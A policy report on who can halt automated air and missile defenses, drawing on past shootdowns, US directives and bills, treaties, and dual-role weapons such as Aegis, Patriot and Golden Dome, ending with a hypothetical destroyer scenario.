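On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The ship's crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats, mistook it for an attacking F-14 fighter. They radioed several warnings and got no answer. The captain decided to fire a little under four minutes after learning of the aircraft.

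Aegis correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but people in the control room reported that it was descending toward them. Switching off the automation would not have corrected their mistake. Closer attention to the computer's data might have saved the plane, whereas the Patriot crews in 2003 needed to trust their computer less.

The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides had followed the same aircraft as Vincennes and correctly judged that it was not a threat. He didn't intervene when Vincennes prepared to fire, because he assumed that the more advanced ship's crew knew something he did not. Allowing anyone to call a halt works only if people are willing to call one when a better-equipped crew seems confident.

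The attack on USS Stark, less than 14 months earlier, had also made crews more ready to shoot. The Navy had told captains more firmly that they need not wait for an attacker to fire first. This made a repeat of the Stark attack less likely, but it could also be expected to increase the risk of firing at the wrong target, because crews needed less evidence before firing and were no better able to tell an airliner from a fighter.

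On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air defense unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at US forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. According to Iran's investigators, the unit had moved and its crew had not realigned the system with north, so its reading of the airliner's direction was off by more than 100 degrees. An operator reported a target, got no reply from the command center, and fired anyway. A second missile followed about half a minute later.

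Iran was investigating its own armed forces and had an interest in blaming one crew. Canada, which lost many citizens and residents on the flight, rejected Iran's explanation as incomplete. But if the explanation is broadly right, a halt was already in force, because Iranian procedure did not allow the operator to fire without approval, even if the crew lost contact with headquarters. US units keep fighting if they lose contact.

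Nobody had to trigger that halt, so making it easier to trigger would have achieved nothing. Its weakness was that a frightened operator could ignore it. A lock that needed a code from headquarters would have been harder to ignore, but it would also have disabled the unit whenever an enemy jammed its communications.

It would have been simpler for Iran to close its airspace. With no airliners in the sky, the operator's mistake could not have killed any passengers, and the unit could have stayed ready for a real attack. Closing the airspace before the missile launches might have warned the United States, but that concern was much weaker once the missiles had landed, several hours before flight 752 took off.

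### Fighters shooting down fighters

Two recent accidents are weak evidence about automated defenses, because other aircraft apparently fired the shots. The United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait in March 2026, during the war with Iran, and a Kuwaiti fighter pilot reportedly shot them down. On 4 December 2026, a US F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) quotes the US military's explanation, "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft."

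A rule about halting Patriot or Aegis would not have prevented either accident. Both accidents are still useful for comparison because they show that people also shoot down friendly aircraft when they control weapons directly. Judging an automatic mode requires knowing whether it makes more of these mistakes than a crew would in the same airspace, and a few famous accidents can't establish that.

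### Getting a warning to the crew

In most of these shootdowns, someone outside the crew knew or could have found out what the aircraft was.

| Aircraft | Who could have recognized it | Why that did not stop the shot |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Controllers who knew its route | The battery had only an indirect link to headquarters |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Controllers who knew its route | The crew was firing at a supposed missile, so nobody looked for a jet |
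| Second F/A-18F, 2024 | Its own crew and the staff's lawyer | People ignored or missed the calls, and no order followed |
| Flight 655, 1988 | The captain of USS Sides | He assumed that Vincennes knew more |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Civilian air traffic controllers | The operator fired without reaching the command center |

On a firing range, anyone can call a cease-fire. An air defense could come closer to that by letting pilots and controllers order a short pause against one track, over a channel that verifies their identity. This would make the defense easier to halt, so it should also cause more false halts.

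Suppose 20 people can order the pause, and each does so wrongly in 0.5% of correct engagements. About 9.5% of correct engagements would then be paused needlessly. In the earlier example of a missile heading for a town, losing the first of two shots leads to about 1.1 extra deaths, so needless pauses would cause about 0.1 extra deaths per correct engagement on average.

If 2% of engagements are wrong and the people who can call a pause catch 80% of those mistakes in time, pausing saves an average of 2.4 lives per engagement when the aircraft at risk is an airliner carrying 150 people. For a two-seat fighter, it saves only 0.03 lives, fewer than it loses. Pausing near fighters saves more lives than it loses only if more than about 6% of engagements are wrong. At Patriot's 2003 error rate of 18%, it would save about three times as many lives as it lost.

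The 80% figure is probably optimistic. In the Gettysburg incident, the second jet's crew could see the missile coming and could object by radio. The pilots of flights 655 and 752 did not know that anyone was about to shoot, so a warning would have had to come from a controller who could see both the airliner's flight plan and the target on the air defense crew's screen.

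## What laws, policies and contracts say about halting defenses

The rules on who may halt a Patriot battery would have to change before a pilot or an air traffic controller could pause one. Some existing rules specify who must approve a weapon before an armed force can build or field it, and others specify what means of halting it must be available once it is in use.

A government can relax the first kind of rule for defenses while keeping the second, the duty to keep a halt. That might get an anti-drone gun to a base like Tower 22 sooner, and the crew could still stop the gun when a friendly helicopter came in to land. Relaxing the second kind is closer to the inversion claim but still different, because a weapon may be easy to halt even if no rule requires it.

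### The Pentagon's directive

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) is the main US policy on weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves. It binds the department but isn't a law. Three senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding.

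Many defenses are exempt from this review. One exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that engage objects rather than people and are used "for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" on an installation with personnel, or on a ship or other platform with people on board. Another covers supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles and vessels on operations.

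An exempt weapon still needs realistic tests, trained operators and approval through the ordinary purchasing process. Officials must also record why it is exempt, once before development and once before fielding. A commander needs specific approval to use it in a way the exemption doesn't cover.

Exempt systems must still have a way to be halted. Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must give trained operators clear procedures to activate and deactivate its functions. It must also complete engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement." Designers therefore have to build in an automatic halt.

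The US exemption from senior approval covers only defenses that operators can halt. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operators can intervene and end engagements before the damage becomes unacceptable. A defense that nobody could stop in time would not meet that definition, so its developers would need senior officials' approval.

The directive doesn't specify how hard a halt may be to trigger, including how many people must agree, what rank they must hold or how many seconds it may take. A rule that two people must agree could be clear to a trained operator, but if the second vote often arrived late, the crew could hardly be described as able to intervene in time. Letting one person stop the firing and requiring a second to extend the halt would fit the directive much better.

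The exemption also covers air bases more clearly than towns. "Installation with personnel" suggests a military site, so a new weapon that protected only a city might need the full senior review. Pentagon lawyers may read the phrase more broadly. If they don't, the exemption shares the self-defense exception's weakness of helping soldiers more reliably than civilians.

The Pentagon has since tried to speed up approvals further. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes a September 28 memo on defending bases, critical infrastructure and other sites in the United States against drones. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to treat any delay in handling counter-drone requests as an operational risk. The memo's targets include slow safety reviews, and it aims to cut the approval time for tested software systems from months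 to days or weeks. Hegseth issued a corrected version in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

Part of the reasoning behind the inversion claim is that people may die if a defense arrives late, and the memo applies this reasoning to paperwork. The reported changes affect how soon a crew gets its weapon, not how the crew stops it. However, a safety review is one way someone might discover that a halt works badly, so hurrying the review could weaken halts indirectly.

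### An overdue update

In June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* puts the deadline in early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, although *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that its leaders were by then setting deadlines for that new command. The directive's 2023 text is therefore still the best guide to US policy.

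A Defense Department official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities." The 2023 text sets a looser requirement, "appropriate levels of human judgment," and one of its exemptions covers weapons that can fire without an operator's approval. The official may only have meant that a person chooses the weapon's mode and can intervene.

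If the update required a person to approve every shot, it would ban Patriot's automatic mode, and crews could not keep up with a large, fast raid. Dropping the requirement that operators be able to deactivate a weapon would remove the main policy obstacle to a defense that nobody can halt.

Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that he feared the department would change its policy without thinking through the consequences. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon and ran the aircraft identification experiments described earlier, is less worried because he trusts the military to prioritize reliability. Reliability makes a weapon less likely to select the wrong target, but a very reliable weapon can still be hard to stop when it does.

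Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the directive's definitions need updating because there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. For air defenses, the most important definition is "operator-supervised." If that term came to cover any weapon with someone at the console, an exempt defense would no longer need a way to halt it in time. Hawley's studies of Patriot crews suggest that having someone at the console is often not enough.

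### The Senate's defense bill

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, which is one reason members of Congress want to put similar rules into law. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. It would require autonomous weapons to have mechanisms that let commanders or operators intervene in or end the use of force "when appropriate given system design," and only "to the maximum extent practicable."

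Some qualification is reasonable, since nobody can recall shells that a Phalanx gun has already fired. But a designer could leave out a halt and then argue that the design made a halt inappropriate. The bill applies the same two qualifications to a way to take manual control when an enemy jams or deceives the weapon. Manual control would help a defense only if the crew could decline to use it, because jamming may come with a raid too fast to fight by hand.

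Under a separate clause for defenses, nothing in Kelly's bill prohibits autonomous weapons designed to intercept incoming threats, "where human supervision remains part of the operational design." This protects supervised defenses from a ban, but probably not from the duty to have a means of terminating force. Supervised defenses would also avoid a new certification by the Pentagon's director of operational testing, which applies only to weapons that can select and engage targets without supervision. Like the directive, the bill eases approval for defenses but still requires a means of halting them.

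The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the annual defense bill, which it finished on June 10. The draft's text on autonomous weapons largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and includes substantial parts of Kelly's, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

On its face, the committee's text in the U.S. Senate's *S. 4784* (2026) is stricter about halts than Kelly's bill. It would require a way for commanders or operators to intervene or terminate force "at all stages" of a mission, with the same qualifications about design and practicability as in Kelly's bill. For an interceptor, "all stages" should include the time after launch, so the clause would favor an in-flight abort wherever the design allows one.

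The committee then exempted most of the weapons discussed in this report. Operator-supervised weapons that intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks" would be free of the committee's bill's policy on human oversight, its review before fielding and its duty to provide a means of terminating force. The exemption comes from the Coons–Reed bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, and is broader than Kelly's clause. It is also broader than the directive's exemption, which is limited to local defense of bases and crewed platforms, so it would cover a battery that protected only a city.

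A defense would still need some kind of override to qualify for the exemption, because the bill describes operator-supervised weapons as ones designed to let operators override them. But the bill sets no standard for how fast the override must work, whereas the directive requires one that works before the damage becomes unacceptable. Exempt defenses would remain subject to the bill's ban on autonomous weapons using lethal force without appropriate human judgment. The Pentagon could also keep its stricter directive, since a department can require more than the law does.

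Coons and Reed had proposed another exemption, which the committee left out. It would have covered a weapon that nobody continuously monitors, if the defense secretary found it safer and more reliable than the supervised alternatives and no congressional defense committee objected within 30 days. The idea deserves serious consideration, because supervisors would make a defense worse if their false halts caused more deaths than they prevented. But it needs good evidence, and Patriot fired only 11 times in the 2003 war, far too few to settle whether it would do better without its crew.

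The committee's text would also create a central record of incidents with autonomous weapons, including near misses and cases where a weapon selected a target its commander did not intend, even if it never fired. Supervised defenses seem to be exempt from the duty to halt but not from this reporting. However, the whole section covers only "lethal" autonomous weapons, and a lawyer might argue that an interceptor aimed at an unmanned missile isn't lethal.

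If incidents involving defenses were reported, crews could better estimate how often their system is wrong, which they need to know to judge when to halt it. They would learn less about false halts, because the bill lists malfunctions, mistaken targets and failures of human control, but not cases where a crew stopped a working defense and let a missile through.

None of this is law. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by October 15 the full House had passed its version of the annual defense bill, while the Senate's had passed only in committee. The House version is less detailed, and the Arms Control Association called the future of the Senate's autonomy rules uncertain. Congress was still working on the bill in early December.

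### Broader exemptions in the House

A separate House bill would require human oversight of autonomous weapons but exempt missile defenses almost completely (Axios, *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, 2026). Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* in July. It would require the Pentagon to name the person responsible for authorizing, supervising and terminating each use of force by an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon. For the first five years, someone would also have to check each target against a source that does not rely only on AI.

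The sponsors' decision to exempt missile defenses from the target check is understandable, because a ship with 16 seconds to decide may have no second source to consult. Exempting them from the requirement to name the person who can terminate the firing is much harder to justify, because that person can be named months in advance. Clearly assigning that job might have helped on the night USS Gettysburg fired at US Navy jets.

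The bill's wording is also a problem because it exempts any "United States missile defense system." Unlike the Senate committee's text, it does not require an operator to supervise the system. Patriot, a missile defense system, also shoots at aircraft. Read literally, the exemption would cover Patriot when it engages a crewed plane, where halting is most likely to save someone. A better exemption would depend on the target as well as the weapon.

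A second clause exempts other defenses, such as a gun that shoots down drones, but only when the incoming weapons are "used against the United States or the armed forces of the United States." A US crew using such a gun to protect an ally's town would have to meet the bill's requirements, although it might have just as little time to respond.

The bill expressly leaves Directive 3000.09 in place, so the Pentagon's halt rules would still apply to everything the bill exempts. It also calls for a Pentagon report on how far the new procedures prevented or delayed the use of force. This would come close to counting false halts, which the Senate's incident record would largely omit. However, the exempt missile defenses would not follow the new procedures, so the report would not cover the weapons for which false halts do the most harm.

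Barrett had earlier proposed a shorter rule in the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It would prohibit the use of AI in "offensive lethal force" by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment, but the defense secretary could waive the prohibition. The amendment doesn't need to list exempt defenses because it covers only offensive force.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the Washington policy group ARI, proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a person to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and "time-critical defensive systems" would be exempt. The authors reason that a person with less time would only rubber-stamp the machine's choice.

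Exempting the whole category may be broader than necessary. In the earlier ship example, a five-second pause still left time for a shot at a supersonic missile. The same pause would leave no time to intercept if the last useful moment to fire were only three seconds away. A rule could require the pause except when it would eliminate the last chance to intercept. The computer already has to calculate the last useful moment to fire, so it could apply the exception by itself.

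### When the supplier can stop the weapon

A private company may be able to restrict, update or switch off the software that modern weapons depend on, so a halt can come from outside the armed forces. The issue became public in February 2026, in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. According to NOTUS, Claude can analyze large amounts of data and help troops identify likely targets. Anthropic would not accept Claude's use for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance.

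A defense official told The Washington Post that the Pentagon had asked Anthropic whether it could use Claude to help stop a hypothetical nuclear missile attack on the United States. According to the official, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered in effect that officials could call the company and work it out. Anthropic called that account false and told NBC News that every version of the contract terms it had proposed would have allowed its models to support missile defense.

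Both sides had an interest in their own version, because the Pentagon wanted terms without such restrictions and Anthropic wanted to seem a dependable supplier. Anthropic's statement is specific about what the contract would have allowed, which matters more than what either man said in the meeting. If the statement is accurate, the company was proposing limits on autonomous weapons with an exception for missile defense, roughly what Congress later drafted.

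The official's version would be a very bad way to run a defense, because permission to defend has to be in place before an attack. Some ballistic missiles would land before a ten-minute phone call ended, and even against an intercontinental missile, the call would take time that commanders need for other decisions.

But permission in a contract does not settle whether the supplier can still cut off the software. NSPM-11 bars suppliers from disabling fielded systems without approval, so in effect a halt by a supplier now requires both the supplier and the government to agree.

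A second vote is easier to justify here than in a control room. A company's staff can't see the battery's radar and may not know that a raid is under way. Their halt might stop every battery that uses the software, and the crews might have no way to lift it. An enemy who stole the company's credentials could impose the same halt. But these reasons also apply to many offensive weapons, and the bar covers fielded systems in general, so it doesn't treat defenses differently.

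A supplier may also be the first to discover a dangerous fault. If a company learned that an update made its software mistake climbing airliners for missiles, waiting two weeks for approval to disable it could lead to hundreds of deaths. The bar on disabling software without approval would be safer if it also required suppliers to warn crews at once, because crews can halt their own batteries without asking the company or the White House.

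### Rules outside the United States

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. The treaty defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence," so a crew firing interceptors at what it thinks is an enemy aircraft has the same duty as a crew bombing a bridge.

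Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regards the duty as binding on all states under customary law. The duty requires only what is feasible, so a crew with two seconds to act doesn't break the law by failing to stop. A procedure that made stopping infeasible would be harder to defend. If an operator recognizes an airliner but can't stop the missile because a second officer hasn't agreed, the armed force itself created that obstacle. The duty exists mainly to protect civilians, so it would have mattered for Iran Air Flight 655 but gives little protection to a friendly military jet such as the Tornado.

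In 2021, the Red Cross proposed new rules that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and limit the rest. The rest would need effective human supervision and "timely intervention and deactivation." The rules would also restrict their targets, area and duration of use, and keep them away from civilians. Most air defenses would meet the limit on targets when they fire at missiles, but a battery beside a busy air corridor would have trouble meeting the limit on civilians. The proposal makes no exception for defenses, and its requirement of "timely" deactivation would rule out any halt procedure that regularly took longer than the engagement.

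Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a UN treaty on conventional weapons. A group of experts had until the treaty's review conference in November 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement. The group works by consensus, so any government can block a duty to halt. In its 2023 report, the group agreed that states should, where necessary, limit a weapon's targets and how long, where and at what scale it operates, and that they should train its operators. Limits on time and area act as halts set in advance. The report did not set a separate, easier standard for defenses.

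The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is closer to Directive 3000.09. It isn't legally binding, but the dozens of states that have endorsed it agree to have appropriate safeguards against failures, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration makes no exception for defenses, but each state can decide what is "appropriate", including a more demanding procedure for halting a missile defense than an attack drone.

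Israel has the most experience with automated missile defense but has published the least about its rules. It has no public equivalent of the US directive. In the UN talks, it has opposed a new treaty and argued that the right degree of human involvement depends on the weapon and the circumstances. That position would allow Israel to make Iron Dome harder to halt than offensive weapons, but it doesn't show that Israel has done so.

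| Text | Easier approval for defenses? | Must a defense keep a halt? | Could the halt be harder than for offense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, in force | Yes | Yes | Yes, if operators can still intervene in time |
| Kelly's bill, proposed | Yes | Yes, as far as practicable | Yes |
| Senate committee's bill, proposed | Yes | Only an override, as a condition of the exemption | Yes, with few limits |
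| Beyer's House bill, proposed | Not covered | No, but the directive still applies | Yes, within the directive |
| Additional Protocol I | No | Crews must stop when feasible | Only if it doesn't prevent a feasible stop |
| Red Cross position | No | Yes | Only if intervention stays timely |
| UN experts' 2023 report | No | No specific duty | Yes |
| Political Declaration | No | Yes, but not legally binding | Yes |
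| Israeli policy | No public rule | No public rule | Nothing public forbids it |

Nearly all of these texts would permit defenses to be harder to halt than offensive weapons, but none requires it. An armed force that wanted this difference would have to write it into its own rules of engagement, crew procedures or weapon software. Governments keep much of that material secret, so outsiders might learn of the change only from an inquiry into a later shootdown.

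## Whether separate rules can hold when one system both attacks and defends

To make defenses harder to halt than offensive weapons, an armed force would have to decide which shots count as defense. This is harder when interceptors and strike weapons share ships or software, as they often do. A dual-role system is a weapon, launcher or control network that can be used both to intercept attacks and to carry them out.

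### How far the roles overlap

The SM-6, a long-range missile on US Navy ships, can hit aircraft, missiles and other ships. *The Aegis Warship* (Morton, 2016) reports that the destroyer USS John Paul Jones intercepted ballistic and cruise missile targets in tests, using the SM-6 and an older missile. In January 2016, the same ship sank a retired frigate with an SM-6. Russia has used air defense missiles for attack in combat, firing S-300s at Ukrainian cities.

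The Mk 41 launcher is a block of vertical cells, usually in a ship's deck. One cell can hold an interceptor and the next a Tomahawk cruise missile, which strikes targets on land. The United States also installed Mk 41 cells on land in Romania and Poland, at missile defense sites called Aegis Ashore. Russia complained that these sites could launch Tomahawks and so broke the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The United States answered that the sites lacked the software and equipment to launch them.

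In August 2019, about two weeks after the treaty ended, the Pentagon fired a Tomahawk from a Mk 41 launcher on land in California. The test didn't prove that the European sites could also fire Tomahawks, but it made the American answer less reassuring, because a country can add software and outsiders can't see whether it has. Rich Calabrese of Lockheed Martin told The War Zone that Aegis ships share one software library and that the company can turn its functions on or off for each ship. That would help a designer who wanted to add a separate halt across the whole fleet, but it also means that an attack function missing now could be added later.

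A weapon built only to intercept can also be used in an attack. In May 2023, Ukrainian forces reportedly used a Patriot battery to ambush Russian aircraft over Russia's Bryansk region, shooting down at least four. Some of them were probably on their way to bomb Ukraine, which makes the ambush hard to classify as attack or defense.

In February 2008, the cruiser USS Lake Erie destroyed a failing American spy satellite with an SM-3, a missile built to intercept ballistic missiles. Engineers had modified the software for the job. The US government said it wanted to keep the satellite's toxic fuel from reaching the ground, but Russia suspected the US was testing an anti-satellite weapon.

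The roles may overlap most in the software that assigns weapons to targets. Calabrese says that when Aegis pairs weapons with targets, the options include hitting a threat early, waiting, or trying to "shoot the archer," which means attacking the ship, plane or truck that launches the missiles. The same calculation can therefore cover both defending and attacking.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes a larger network, Ukraine's Delta, which combines data from drones, satellites and acoustic sensors, keeps drones out of each other's way and helps troops tell friend from foe. CSIS expects such software eventually to choose targets and weapons by itself, for both offense and defense, so it wants the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 to treat the software as a weapon in its own right. That would improve oversight, but exempting defensive weapons would then make little sense, because the same "weapon"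 would assign both interceptors and strikes, and the exemption would have to apply to individual shots.

### Golden Dome and the Pentagon's new offices

Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, combines defense and attack. *The Iron Dome for America* (2025), President Trump's original order as published in the Federal Register, asks for interceptors in space and for ways to defeat missile attacks "prior to launch," which could mean bombing a missile on its launcher. If the Pentagon made everything in Golden Dome harder to halt, that would include strikes on another country's territory.

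Golden Dome's first large tests focused on command software and new links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Those links could serve both attack and defense. The defense analyst Todd Harrison told DefenseScoop that satellites that continuously track enemy missiles would also help defeat them before launch.

No space-based interceptor is operational yet. Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that 12 contractors have passed ground tests and that flight tests will begin in 2027. Scoles's *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* (2026) explains that many of the interceptors would hit a missile in its boost phase, while its engines are still firing and before it can release decoys. The missile may then still be over the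 country that launched it, and it may be hard to tell whether the payload is a warhead or a satellite. An interceptor that can hit a climbing rocket could probably hit a satellite too, since a satellite's path is easier to predict.

The Pentagon has also put attack drones and defenses against drones under one manager, who reports to the deputy defense secretary. The job covers "unmanned offensive and defensive systems" (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*), including buying both drones and counter-drone weapons (Collins, 2026, *Pentagon Establishes New Drone Portfolio Manager Role*). The manager oversees Joint Interagency Task Force 401 and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (Seapower Magazine, 2026, *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*). The task force works on defenses against drones, and the group is trying to buy drones in large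 numbers.

In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command that would both buy and use autonomous weapons (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon hopes to have it working by October 2027. Its mission statement, which Vincent quotes from a November 30 memo, uses the term "unmanned capabilities" and doesn't separate attack from defense.

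Nothing published about either organization includes rules for halting weapons, but whoever buys a weapon can decide what controls it has. A single buyer might order the same stop button for every drone. That would be cheap and make training simple, but it would make defenses as easy to halt as attacks. The buyer could instead require software that records what each shot is aimed at, so that a commander could halt strikes and leave interceptions running.

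### Earlier attempts to draw the line

Long before Aegis, diplomats argued over whether offensive weapons could be distinguished from defensive ones. At disarmament talks between the world wars, the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga remarked that whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on which end of it you see. John Simon, the British foreign secretary, disagreed with that kind of argument because he thought any practical person could still classify plenty of cases, even if the boundary was blurred.

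The political scientist Robert Jervis discussed both views in a 1978 article about how states frighten one another by arming for their own protection. He argued that a state can make itself safer without alarming its neighbors if other governments can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. It also gets some warning when a neighbor starts buying weapons for an attack.

Jervis thought people could sometimes distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones. Fortifications, for instance, can shelter an attacking army but can't occupy another country. But Egypt needed anti-aircraft weapons to cover its attack on Israel in 1973, even though they seem defensive because they work only when the enemy comes to them.

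An Aegis destroyer raises the same difficulty when it guards an aircraft carrier that is launching strikes. Even if every shot it fires is an interception, each one also helps the attack. A halt rule doesn't have to settle this, because Jervis was asking what can be inferred from a country's weapons about its government's intentions, while a crew deciding whether a halt applies needs to know only what one missile is about to hit.

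The United States and the Soviet Union tried to draw a similar line in the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty. It limited defenses against long-range ballistic missiles, partly to slow the race to build more of those missiles. Both countries still wanted ordinary air defenses, which use similar radars and interceptors. The treaty therefore barred them from giving other systems the ability to stop long-range missiles and from testing those systems "in an ABM mode," a phrase it did not define.

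The two governments spent years working out what the treaty meant. In 1978 they adopted an agreed statement on its terms, and Buchheim (1978) added in *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* that doubts about individual radars would go to a joint commission. That body, the Standing Consultative Commission (1985), later recorded both countries' promise not to operate air defenses at a test range while firing long-range missiles toward it or launching ABM interceptors there, because each might mistake the other's activity for a forbidden test.

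The treaty also allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward. The Soviet Union built a large radar deep inside Siberia, near Krasnoyarsk. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1* includes instructions for American negotiators to try to get the radar dismantled. The Soviet government admitted in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty.

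By the 1990s, better defenses against shorter-range missiles had made the boundary unclear again. In 1997, officials signed separate agreements on lower- and higher-velocity systems, according to the Acronym Institute. The agreements never took effect, and the United States left the treaty in 2002. FAS's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Texts* lists more than 40 documents from the treaty's lifetime, though many deal with routine matters.

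The treaty's line lasted 30 years despite these disputes, partly because each country could watch the other's tests. A rival couldn't watch American software reject an order to halt, so it would have less reason to believe in a separate halt rule. But the rule could work without a rival's trust, because an armed force can inspect its own software and discipline its own officers. The treaty's history therefore probably understates how well an armed force could keep such a rule, but it is a better guide to whether rivals would believe it.

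### What a separate rule could depend on

Separate halt rules need a test that a computer or crew can apply before each shot. The platform is easiest to check because it is the same for every shot. But if a whole destroyer counts as defensive, its Tomahawks become as hard to halt as its interceptors. A commander who wanted to avoid halts could then assign strikes to that ship without mislabeling them.

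Software also tracks which type of missile is in each cell, so a rule based on missile type could work for weapons that can do little besides intercept. The SM-3 destroys its target by colliding with it above the atmosphere, so it can't hit a building, though it can hit a satellite. The rule would fail for the SM-6 and the S-300, because the same missile can be used to defend a ship or a city or to attack one.

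A rule based on place might cover only targets within 50 km of the ship or town being protected, which a computer could check against a map. It would exclude the ambush over Bryansk, most strikes on distant launchers, and boost-phase interceptors, which have to hit missiles soon after launch. Commanders could stretch the rule by moving a battery toward the border, and at sea the protected area would move with the ship.

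Crews once set part of the operating mode for the whole ship. Older Aegis ships ran one computer program against ballistic missiles and another against aircraft, Calabrese says, and crews had to switch between them. Newer ships handle both at once, and crews can allow automatic firing at some threats but not others. Software could easily make automatic mode harder to halt, but a commander could then protect a weapon from being halted by selecting that mode. The weapon would also be hardest to stop when people were doing the least to control it.

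The best way to separate the rules for a system that both attacks and defends is by target. Halts could be harder only for shots at a weapon already in flight toward something the defense protects. Iron Dome and Patriot already use flight paths to decide what to engage, so the necessary information often exists before the shot. The harder halt would not apply to shots at a satellite, a bomber that hadn't yet released a weapon, or a missile truck on the ground, even if the truck might fire soon.

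Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has come close to describing this rule. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that he gave the example of having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He said an autonomous response would be low-risk because "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you."

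Michael nevertheless rejected separate terms for defenses in the Pentagon's contract with Anthropic. By his account, the company offered one exception for the hypersonic missile and another for a drone swarm, and he replied that he couldn't predict every use the Pentagon would need over 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of this account. He has a point about lists of exceptions, but a rule for any weapon in flight toward a protected place would cover both examples without naming either.

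Commanders could still stretch a rule based on targets. They might draw a larger protected area, or have the computer accept weaker signs that an object is a missile. Patriot's criteria for recognizing anti-radiation missiles were too broad in 2003, even though no one was trying to cheat. Software can log such changes, and an armed force could require a senior officer outside the unit to approve them. The greatest temptation would be to extend "in flight" to "about to launch," as Golden Dome's founding order does by counting attacks on unlaunched missiles as part of the shield.

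More seriously, the rule relies on the computer to recognize the target. It would probably have made both of Patriot's mistaken shots in 2003 harder to halt, because the computer had reported each target as a missile. One remedy is to remove the added difficulty of halting as soon as a credible source outside the crew identifies the target as friendly, as someone did by radio when USS Gettysburg fired at US Navy jets.

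### A destroyer that is defending and attacking

Suppose four trucks on a hostile coast have each fired a missile at a destroyer 150 km offshore. The missiles fly at 300 m/s and will arrive in a little over eight minutes. A radar aircraft warns the ship, which prepares to intercept the missiles and fires SM-6s at the trucks. The SM-6s take two and a half minutes to reach them.

Headquarters orders a halt because a drone has filmed what may be 40 civilians sheltering beside the trucks that haven't been hit. Two trucks are already burning, and two more SM-6s are on their way to the others.

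All the numbers here are invented. Each missile that gets through kills 20 sailors, and the ship's interceptors stop 90% of missiles. The two remaining trucks have two more missiles each, and if the trucks survive there is a 50% chance that they fire all four. The ship's crew can destroy its own missiles in flight. There is a 30% chance that the civilians are really there, and all of them will die if the SM-6s arrive. The table leaves out the truck crews.

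| What the crew stops | Expected deaths on the ship | Expected deaths ashore | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Only shots at the trucks | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Only shots at incoming missiles | 80 | 12 | 92 |
| Everything | 120 | 0 | 120 |

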